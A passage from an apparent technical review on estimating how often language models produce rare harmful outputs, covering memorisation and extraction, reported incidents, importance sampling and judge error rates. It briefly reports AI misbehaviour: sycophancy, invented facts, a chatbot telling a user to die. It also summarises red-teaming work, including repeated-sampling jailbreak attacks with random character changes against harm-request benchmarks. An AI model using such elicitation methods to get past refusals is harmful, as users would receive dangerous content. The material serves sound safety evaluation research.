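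## How new harmful text differs from memorised text

A model that recommends a dangerous dose may have made up the number or copied it from a web page in its training data. Developers can look for the source of a copied number and remove it, but they have nothing to remove if the number is new. Searching the web for the model's answer won't always show whether it was copied, because short phrases can match by chance and a reworded copy may not match anything.

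### Text in the weights and text in the output

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes memorisation as a fact about a model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights store that text in some form. Extraction happens when the model reproduces the text exactly or almost exactly. Only memorised passages can be extracted, but some may never appear in the model's output.

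*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for memorisation. Researchers take 100 tokens from a training document, prompt the model with the first 50, and check whether it continues with the other 50.

A perfect copy in the output isn't always evidence of memorisation. A chatbot given the first line of a Harry Potter book and told to repeat it will do so whether or not the book was in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a model 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and told it to repeat each one. The model repeated both sets equally often.

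### Why a match needs about 50 tokens

According to Cooper, researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 English words. Shorter matches may be common phrases or words the model took from the prompt.

A model is much less likely to match a long passage by chance than a short one. Suppose a model has never seen a passage but assigns each token in it a probability of 0.5, given the preceding tokens. It would reproduce 10 tokens of the passage once in 1,024 attempts, but 50 tokens only about once in 10¹⁵.

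Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared how often OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, reproduces training text and new text. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. Prompted with the preceding 50 tokens and using greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent copying. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, and that passage turned out to be in the training data.

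Cooper's essay criticises another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for counting much shorter matches. That paper reported that fine-tuned chat models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Its researchers gave the models detailed plot summaries, sampled 100 answers to each, and counted every run of five or more words that also appeared in the book. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a capable model might well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised anything.

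When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, their method still counted 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* as reproduced. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine copies. It is unclear how much the short matches inflate the totals, because the paper doesn't compare these results with results for books published after the models were trained.

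A longer passage can also count as memorised at a lower probability. Cooper and colleagues propose treating a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than nearly all comparable passages from outside the training data. In the Wikipedia test, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count, while a 50-token ending needed only about nine in a million.

This makes short, rare, harmful phrases very hard to classify. "Mix the vinegar with bleach" is only five words. If it appears in one answer in a thousand, its probability is far too low to show that the model memorised it, although it may have. The Java bugs that Guo and colleagues found in both the models' code and the original programs are also hard to classify, because a line of code is often shorter than 50 tokens.

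### How many samples it takes to extract a passage

Under greedy decoding, a prompt either produces a passage or it doesn't. Sampling makes extraction a matter of probability. If one sample reproduces the passage with probability q, then n independent samples include it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this probability is at least p. Solving for n gives

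n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

For q = 0.001 and a 90% chance of success, n is ln(0.1) / ln(0.999), or about 2,300 samples. One run of the model over the known passage gives the probability of each token, and by the chain rule their product is q, so no sampling is needed to find it.

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that sampling would often produce. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, a model with 12 billion parameters correctly continued an email for 36 tokens under greedy decoding. The next correct token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the output never returned to the email's text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced the whole 50-token continuation with probability 16.2%.

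Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron emails from a smaller model of the same family. With enough samples, the figure could reach 9.04%. To check whether so many samples would eventually produce any email at all, the researchers repeated the test with emails from outside the training data. Even when they required only a 10% chance of success, almost none of these emails appeared until the number of samples, n, passed 50,000.

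Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extend the formula to models that fill in blanks in varying order instead of writing from left to right. Because the order affects the result, they average over several runs to find q.

Some memorised text is too improbable to appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author, and estimated that the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. Only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 samples per passage. The least probable memorised passages had a probability q of about 10⁻²¹ per sample. At a thousand samples a second, a 95% chance of seeing one of them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

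### One target text or countless wordings

The same formula works for harmful answers if q is the elicitation probability. Hayes and colleagues suggest that researchers could use their method to measure the risk of a harmful target text. However, q is difficult to find for a new harmful answer because the answer may take countless forms, and q is the sum of all their probabilities. With a memorised passage, researchers have only one target to score.

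For example, suppose there are 10,000 ways to word the bleach advice, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Together they have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so about 2,300 samples would give a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Somebody who calculated the probability of only one wording would estimate that it takes about 23 million samples.

Hayes and colleagues also define a looser version of extraction, in which any text within a set distance of the target counts, such as one with a few changed tokens. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues found that allowing up to five token changes raised the share of the book extractable within 100,000 samples from 12.3% to at least 18.7%. But two texts that differ by only a few tokens may not be equally safe. Removing "not" from the safety notice "do not mix with bleach" changes one token, so the dangerous new text would still count as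 a near-copy of the original.

A harmful text can therefore be mostly memorised even if the part that makes it harmful is new. When a search finds the source of 95% of the words, the harm may still depend on the other 5%.

### How much ordinary output is copied

Extraction tests are designed to make a model copy its training data. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of copying in ordinary use. The researchers gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 harmless prompts, such as requests for tutorials, stories and film reviews. The companies' training data was secret, so the researchers checked the responses against 10 terabytes of web text instead.

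On average, between 7% and 15% of a model's text was part of a matching string of at least 50 characters (about eight to ten words). Some matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", while others appeared on only a handful of web pages. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

Aerni and colleagues used human writing as a baseline, and its median overlap with the web was zero for all three kinds of text they compared. The average for human film reviews was above 7%, however, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews that matched the web for at least 80% of their length, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

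The study also compared news articles that the models wrote about events from before and after the end of their training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorisation evidently contributes to it. The overlap for later events was still considerable, and must have had other causes, such as stock phrases and passages from older articles.

Those chatbots are now at least two years old, and later studies have used stricter tests. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied three open models and searched each one's complete training data. They drew ten samples of up to 256 tokens for each prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.

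| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The ranges cover four combinations of model and training collection. The 41.4% figure came from OLMo 3 32B, and most of the matches the researchers inspected for that model were code or coding exercises. Text that a model copied at length had usually appeared several times in training, with a median of 4 to 149 occurrences. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models and warn against applying the rates to assistants.

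Two other reports from 2026 also found little copying. *Mimir* (2026) describes a model with fewer than two billion parameters and compares its answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts with about 141 million training documents. Only two of those documents shared a run of 50 or more tokens with an answer. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), researchers had OpenAI models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones. After searching for shared sequences of 8 and 13 words, they concluded that the models hadn't reproduced the originals from 2019, which were probably in the training data. The overlap was slightly higher for GPT-4o, probably because its papers contained near-copies of the abstracts it had received. This test included assistants but covered only research papers.

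Low rates of copying don't rule out memorisation as the source of rare harm. If 1 in 200 answers contains a long copied passage and one in a million is harmful, copying is 5,000 times as common as harm, so every harmful answer could still be a copy. Researchers would have to trace the harmful answers themselves to find out, and these studies traced ordinary ones.

Even a complete search for matching words can miss a copied idea. Barmina and colleagues' software finds exact and nearly exact wording but not paraphrases. If a model rewords a dangerous home remedy, the search may find nothing, even if the remedy is on a thousand web pages.

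### Text assembled from several sources

A model can recombine passages from different sources into a text that is neither a copy nor entirely new. Aerni and colleagues found outputs that matched text on the web for almost their entire length because the model had joined several long snippets from different places. Such an output can look like plagiarism even though nobody had written the whole text before.

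Barmina and colleagues' results suggest how this can happen. When they used the opening of a training document as the prompt, only 1.0–2.2% of the outputs reproduced the document's next 50 tokens. But 9.0–13.6% contained a match of that length, so most of the long matches came from documents other than the one used in the prompt.

Much of this material was licences and code, where such a switch rarely harms anyone. It would be more serious if the opening of a page about one weedkiller led into the mixing instructions for another. Each half would match a real page, but neither page would contain the dangerous advice. As with the wrong dose assembled from two authors' correct statements, a search has to cover the link between the parts as well as the parts.

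A model can also combine facts without copying any wording. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of short texts about places with made-up names. The texts about "City 50337", which stood for Paris, for example, gave only its distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

Across ten fine-tuned models and five hidden cities, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. The training data never named the cities, but someone with a map could have worked them out from it. Abreu and colleagues' earlier model had similarly answered questions that needed facts from two different experts. The hidden-city models had to draw on thousands of measurements, and they did so without writing out any reasoning.

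GPT-3.5 did much worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the texts in the prompt instead of training it on them. They take this as a sign that the models had worked out the city during training rather than when asked.

The result suggests that deleting every document that states a hazardous fact may not keep that fact out of a model, because the remaining documents may still imply it. But the experiment made the inference easy by giving each city a consistent name and supplying thousands of texts about it. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability to make such inferences unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so newer models may be better still.

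### Three reported cases

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, a feature that summarises web pages above the search results, answered a question about cheese sliding off pizza by suggesting adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. The news site 404 Media and others traced the advice to a Reddit user's joke from 11 years earlier, which recommended the same amount. In *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024), Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, cited the glue advice as an example of poor advice from discussion forums.

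The matching quantity and Google's account make a human source very likely. But the feature retrieves web pages and gives their text to the model, so this isn't memorisation in Cooper's sense. It is closer to the chatbot that repeats a line from its prompt. A search for 50 identical tokens would have missed the joke because the model had reworded it. The joke became harmful when the summary presented it as sincere advice. Removing it from the training data would have made little difference if the search engine could still retrieve it.

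In November 2024, CBS News reported that Google's Gemini had told a graduate student in Michigan that he was a burden on society and said "Please die." He had been using it for homework about problems facing older adults. Google called the message a nonsensical response that violated its policies, and said it had acted to prevent similar ones.

That statement doesn't explain the cause. The model could have reproduced a speech from a story, recombined phrases from several hostile texts, or produced a new message after an unlikely token. Something in the conversation may also have made a hostile continuation more probable. The message was about 60 words long, long enough for the 50-token test, so Google could search its training data for it. Google could also rerun the conversation many times to estimate how often the model gives such a reply. Without results from either test, the message can't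 be classed as copied or new.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a hospital with paranoia and later hallucinated. He wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic when it builds up in the body.

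The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody knows how he worded his question or what the model answered. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The response contained a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

If the man received a similar answer, the model could have produced it without copying a harmful document or inventing a fact. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and many sources may say so. The harm would come from giving that answer to somebody asking about food, as with the forum reply about tablets, which was safe only for its original reader. The doctors' test supports this explanation, but it was a different conversation, possibly with a different version of the model. It also can't show whether such an answer was rare.

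### Matching the remedy to the source

Only the glue case has a well-supported source. Developers could investigate the other two much further than outsiders can, because they have the training data and may have the conversations.

Proving that a text is new is harder than proving that it is a copy. One long match is enough to identify a copy, but a search may miss a source because the collection was incomplete or the source used different words. A practical rule is to trace the dangerous claim rather than the whole answer, and to search the prompt as well as the training data. The remedies in the table depend on where the claim came from, and include unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular content from a model.

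| Origin of the harmful claim | Evidence needed | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from training data | A match of about 50 tokens or more that isn't in the prompt, or a probability well above that of similar unseen text | Remove the source and its duplicates before training, or use unlearning afterwards |
| Copied from the prompt | The conversation and any retrieved pages that the model received | Filter retrieved pages and check whether they are serious advice |
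| Recombined | Sources for the separate parts, but none for the combination | Check the finished claim, because every source may be harmless |
| New | A search of the prompt and the complete training data that finds neither the wording nor the claim | Make that kind of answer less probable, or screen answers before users see them |

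## Measuring a rare harmful output for one prompt

Developers can't tell whether a remedy has worked unless they know how often the model gave the harmful answer before and after it. For a single prompt c, that frequency is the elicitation probability, written here as q:

q = Σₓ p(x | c) × h(x; c).

As before, h is 1 if the harm judge marks an answer as harmful and 0 if not. The sum runs over every possible answer, which is too many to list, so researchers estimate q from samples.

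### What a run of harmless answers can rule out

Suppose a tester samples n answers to a prompt and the judge finds all of them harmless. The probability of that result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If q were any higher, so clean a result would be less than 5% likely, so the tester can rule out higher values at 95% confidence. Statisticians call the approximation 3/n the rule of three.

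| Harmless answers, with no harmful ones | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

After 3,000 harmless answers, the true rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000. A single greedy answer is even less informative than the first row of the table, because it isn't a random draw from the distribution.

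Small samples can still show what a model usually does. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared verdicts based on one answer with verdicts based on several, for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The two agreed 92.5% of the time overall and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. That may be enough to learn whether a model normally refuses a request, but a model that gives a harmful answer more than half of the time could still refuse in all three samples.

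The rule of three is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also covers samples with some harmful answers. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applies this bound to language models, with 99% confidence and 1,024 answers per prompt. If none of the answers is harmful, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is 0.45%, or about 1 in 220.

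When a judge returns a score between 0 and 1, a tester can bound the true share of answers above a chosen score by adding a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n) to the observed share, where n is the number of answers and α is the accepted chance of error. For 1,024 answers and 99% confidence, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, about ten times the yes-or-no bound. The margin holds for every cutoff at once, but it doesn't shrink when harm is rare. A tester who cares about rates near 1 in 1,000 therefore does better to fix a cutoff in advance and count answers as harmful or harmless.

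### Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

Scholten and colleagues compared sampling with greedy decoding on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They sampled 1,024 answers to each request from three small models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B) and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was toxic. Average toxicity was higher under sampling than under greedy decoding for all three models. Scholten and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to forget information.

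The sampling used top-p at 0.9, which removes unlikely tokens, so plain sampling might have produced other kinds of harmful answers. The models are also old, and an increase in average toxicity is weak evidence about harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a risk, as in the earlier example where it gave the wrong drug dose every time and sampling did so 90% of the time.

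Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per request, which let them observe much rarer outputs. The table gives the share of the 313 StrongREJECT requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

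Even 10,000 samples leave some uncertainty. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82.1% of the requests, but by the rule of three, the rate for any one of these could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A small number of harmful answers also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. With 10 harmful answers in 10,000 samples, the 95% interval runs from about 4.8 to 18 per 10,000.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. This difference helps explain why the ranking of two models can change with the number of samples, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose model A always answers the same 2% of harmful requests and never answers the others, while model B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt. With one sample per request, A gives harmful answers to 2% of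 requests and B to 0.1%. B overtakes A after 21 samples, and after 1,000 it has given at least one harmful answer to about 63% of requests, while A is still at 2%.

Model B is safer if each person asks once, since it gives a twentieth as many harmful answers as Model A, but Model A is safer against somebody who repeats a request until it works, unless that request is among the 2%. Both rankings are valid, so a tester has to decide which situation matters before choosing how many samples to take.

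### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling spends nearly all its effort on harmless answers. Importance sampling draws answers from another distribution, s, in which harmful answers are common, and then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues use a version of the model shifted towards harm. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing each term of the sum for q by s(x | c):

q = Σₓ p(x | c) × h(x; c) = Σₓ s(x | c) × [p(x | c) / s(x | c)] × h(x; c).

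The ratio in square brackets is the weight of the answer, w(x). The last expression is the average of w(x) × h(x; c) over answers drawn from s, so with k such answers, x₁ to xₖ, the estimate of q is

(1/k) × [w(x₁) h(x₁; c) + … + w(xₖ) h(xₖ; c)].

Each harmful answer adds its weight to the total, and each harmless answer adds nothing. If the shifted model produces a particular answer 2,000 times as often as the original model, that answer has a weight of 1/2,000. The weights can be calculated exactly, because running each model once over the finished answer gives the answer's probability under that model, as with memorised passages.

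The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the procedure equals q. This requires the shifted model to give a positive probability to every harmful answer that the original model could produce.

For example, suppose a prompt has a true rate of 0.0001 and the shifted model answers it harmfully 20% of the time. If every harmful answer has the same weight, the weight is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the shifted model will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. With 500 ordinary samples, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is 0.9999^500, or about 95%.

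The number of harmful answers varies by chance around the expected 100, with a standard deviation of about 9. The estimate is therefore usually within about 18% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

The calculation is much less reliable when the weights differ. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers openly comply with the request, and the other half put the same information in a story. The shifted model produces open answers 20% of the time, but the stories only once in 10,000 times. The weights are then 0.00025 for the open answers and 0.5 for the stories. In about 95% of runs with 500 samples, no harmful story appears, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true rate. When one appears, it adds 0.5 / 500 = 0.001, raising the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The average over many runs is still correct, but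 a tester who does one run will probably get an estimate that looks stable and is too low.

A good sampling distribution must therefore produce the same kinds of harm as the original model, in roughly the same proportions. The ideal one would produce only harmful answers, in exactly those proportions. Every weight would then equal q, so a single sample would be enough to find q. Nobody can sample from this distribution in practice, so Angell and colleagues choose the closest approximation they can find.

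### How the method performed

Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with ordinary sampling on the StrongREJECT requests, using estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples as the reference. Importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 samples, it also found more requests with nonzero risk than ordinary sampling did with 1,000.

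The invented example would save far more, partly because all its weights are equal. The measured saving also depends on the reference, which is imprecise at low rates. The comparison left out requests with no harmful answer in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling gave an estimated rate of 5 in a trillion. Checking that directly would take trillions of samples. The estimate could be much too low if the shifted model missed a common kind of harmful answer.

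The tests also included prompts that don't ask for anything harmful. Twenty invited sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, for example by asking the model to agree that nine-to-five working is outdated. Another 20 invited made-up facts. When asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes replied that it couldn't find any reliable information and sometimes gave a Latin name and a habitat.

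Another model scored these answers for the unwanted trait and for coherence, and an answer counted if it scored at least 50 out of 100 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size for both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It helped more with sycophancy than with hallucination, which was more common on these prompts.

These tests come closer to the careless and false answers that ordinary users might receive, but the prompts were still chosen to provoke such answers. Angell and colleagues explain that a typical safe prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour too rarely for 10,000 ordinary samples to provide a reference rate. The method could be most useful for such prompts, but its accuracy on them is unknown. Rewording a request can also change the rate of harmful outputs by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording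 may not apply to another.

Their method needs access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial assistants. Because of limited computing power, they tested only single questions and only models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. In principle, the same formula also covers reasoning models and conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight includes the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. For a conversation, the weights of all the turns are multiplied together, and a simulated user has to supply the replies.

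However, longer texts may make the weights more uneven. If one model gives each token in a 1,000-token text a probability 1% higher than another model does, it gives the whole text a probability about 21,000 times higher. A method that works well for short answers could therefore need many more samples for long reasoning.

### Editing answers to reach the tail

Researchers can also reach the tail without a shifted model. Dorman and colleagues start with an ordinary answer and change it repeatedly, keeping changes that bring it closer to the behaviour of interest. The procedure comes from rare-event simulation in physics and chemistry and has four steps.

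1. Sample an answer from the model and calculate its score for the behaviour.
2. Choose a random position in the answer, keep the text before it, and let the model write the rest again.
3. Accept the new version if its score is at least as high. If the score is lower, accept the new version with probability e^(b × (new score − old score)), where b is a positive number that sets the strength of the bias.
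4. Repeat from step 2 with the version just kept.

With b = 0.5, for example, a new version that scores two points lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. Accepting some lower-scoring versions keeps the process from getting stuck at the nearest high score. After enough steps, the process produces each text with a probability proportional to p(x | c) × e^(b × score). Because the form of this distribution is known, researchers can reweight the samples to recover the original probabilities, as in importance sampling.

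Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. Every story continued the same opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. The score was the automated readability index,

4.71 × (characters / words) + 0.5 × (words / sentences) − 21.43.

A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The model is supposed to write for young children, so difficult text served as the unwanted behaviour. The researchers used ten strengths of bias towards difficult text and ten towards simple text, and combined the results with 200,000 ordinary samples. For comparison, they drew about 4.2 million ordinary samples, which required generating a similar number of tokens.

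The researchers could compare the two methods directly for common scores. For rare scores, the editing method gave narrower error ranges and reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. But some of its estimates for rare scores changed substantially when the researchers doubled the number of steps. They think these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which may be enough to tell a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

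The method also found text that no human would write. One story introduced a friend called "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" dozens of times. The model gave this story a high probability for text so unlike its training data, and Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model resorts to repetition in unfamiliar contexts. The example supports the earlier argument that such text comes from a model's errors. But the score is also partly responsible, because it counts a very long nonsense word as difficult vocabulary. A search for extreme scores will find texts whose scores are extreme because of flaws in the scoring method, and a score for harm could have the same problem.

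A yes-or-no harm judge can't guide this search. If nearly every answer scores 0, changing one harmless answer into another leaves the score unchanged, so the process accepts every such change and has no more direction than ordinary sampling. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother score, such as the number of words associated with unsafe content. That would help find an answer that recommends bleach, but it might not help find one that gives a wrong drug dose, since such an answer can look just like a correct one.

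The TinyStories test therefore shows that the method can measure a numerical property of short texts from a tiny model. It does not show whether anyone can construct a harm score smooth enough to guide the search in a modern assistant. The method also requires generating roughly 400 million tokens per score for a single prompt, although Dorman and colleagues note that large companies process far more in ordinary use.

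### Copying promising beginnings

A newer method uses a yes-or-no judge only at the end. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once with the original model. At intervals, they pause and use the model's internal activations to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy answers in small groups that seem likely to become harmful and drop some from large groups that seem unlikely to, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

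Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and 98 of them begin as refusals while 2 begin to comply. After copying and dropping, each group has 50 answers. Each refusal now has a weight of 0.98 / 50 = 0.0196, and each compliant beginning has a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. If five of the compliant beginnings become harmful answers and none of the refusals do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

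Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, though poor grouping makes it less precise. In their experiments, the method was more efficient than ordinary sampling on several safety tasks. Researchers can also reuse the same samples if they later change the definition of harm, whereas samples from a model shifted towards one kind of harm may be a poor basis for measuring another. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders who can only send prompts to a commercial assistant can't use it.

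### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods estimate how often the judge will flag an answer, which may differ from how often the answer is really harmful. If t is the true rate, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

q = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f.

When harm is rare, even a tiny f can account for most of q. If 1 in 100,000 answers is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones, q is about eleven times the true rate. Drawing more samples, or drawing them more efficiently, makes the estimate of q more precise but doesn't correct this error. Harmful answers that the judge misses lower q. If the judge catches only half of them, 3,000 answers without a flag rule out only rates above about 1 in 500.

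*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined false alarms by the StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used, with what amounts to the same cutoff. People reviewed 6,642 answers that the judge had flagged and found 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common, which fits the counts.)

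Many of these answers came from deliberate attacks, some of which distort a model's output. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request with random changes to the characters, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. Angell and colleagues used plainly worded requests, so their share of false alarms may have been much lower. If the share were the same, their average rates would be about 4.6 times too high. A single flagged answer would then probably be a false alarm, but at least one of 20 flagged answers to the same request would almost certainly be harmful if the judge's errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request.

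Different judges also make different mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers. People had labelled 48 of the answers (4.6%) as harmful, while the share labelled harmful by each evaluator ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

| Evaluator | Harmful answers missed, out of 48 | Harmless answers flagged, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
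| Word matching | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 answers, or 5.6%, close to the human figure. But people had labelled only 13 of those 58 as harmful. The overall rate was close because the false positives nearly offset the harmful answers it missed. A judge can therefore produce a believable rate even when most of the answers it flags are not harmful.

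The measured rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an answer as harmful. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only the maximum score did. Borderline answers are common. Angell and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, which contains a warning that making a fake passport is illegal, followed by general steps "for educational purposes". The answer scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

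Human labels depend on a definition too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people judged whether an answer was an attempt to comply with a harmful request, so it could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. That standard doesn't suit an innocent medical question, where the answer is meant to help but could be dangerous if it gives the wrong dose, so whoever judges it has to know the correct one.

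When harm is rare, people can check for false alarms with fairly little work. If a judge flags 10 of 10,000 answers, a person can read all ten. Harmful answers that the judge misses are much harder to find. If it missed 10 among the other 9,990, a person who read 300 of those at random would have only about a 26% chance of finding even one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for the answers its judge had flagged.

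## Estimating harm across many prompts and in deployment

A deployed model answers millions of different prompts, too many for anyone to measure the elicitation probability of each. Developers have to estimate the total harm from a sample of prompts, but most of the risk may come from prompts outside the sample.

### From one prompt to many

Suppose a model will receive n prompts with elicitation probabilities q₁, q₂, … qₙ. Jones and colleagues use three measures of their combined risk. Worst-prompt risk is the highest of the n probabilities, and it matters most when somebody can find the riskiest prompt and send it repeatedly. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once:

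aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ).

In the earlier example of a million prompts, each with a one-in-a-million elicitation probability, the expected number of harmful answers is 1. The aggregate risk is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. There is a 37% chance of no harmful answer, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of more than one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate the aggregate risk by the expected number, but the two are close only when the expected number is far below 1.

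| Expected number of harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

In the example, the worst-prompt risk is one in a million, and no prompt exceeds the 0.5 threshold. Suppose instead that one of the million prompts always produces a harmful answer and the others never do. The expected number of harmful answers is still 1, but the worst-prompt risk and the aggregate risk are both 100%.

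If prompts are drawn independently at random from a large population, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a given number of draws depends only on the population's average elicitation probability. For a million draws, that chance is 63% whether every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting harm or one prompt in a million always does. But a tester who measured the exact elicitation probabilities of 1,000 random prompts would find the risk in the first population and have a 99.9% chance of missing it in the second.

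Real prompts aren't fully independent either. If a risky prompt spreads online, thousands of people may send it on the same day.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from unseen prompts by extending the trend among the riskiest prompts in a test. Their method has five steps.

1. Draw m test prompts, for example 1,000, from the same source as the deployment prompts, and measure the elicitation probability q of each.
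2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). The score rises with q. It is −2.63 when q is one in a million, −1.53 when q is 1 in 100, and 0.37 when q is 1 in 2.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of test prompts that scored at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, the shares run from 1/1,000 for the highest score to 10/1,000 for the tenth.
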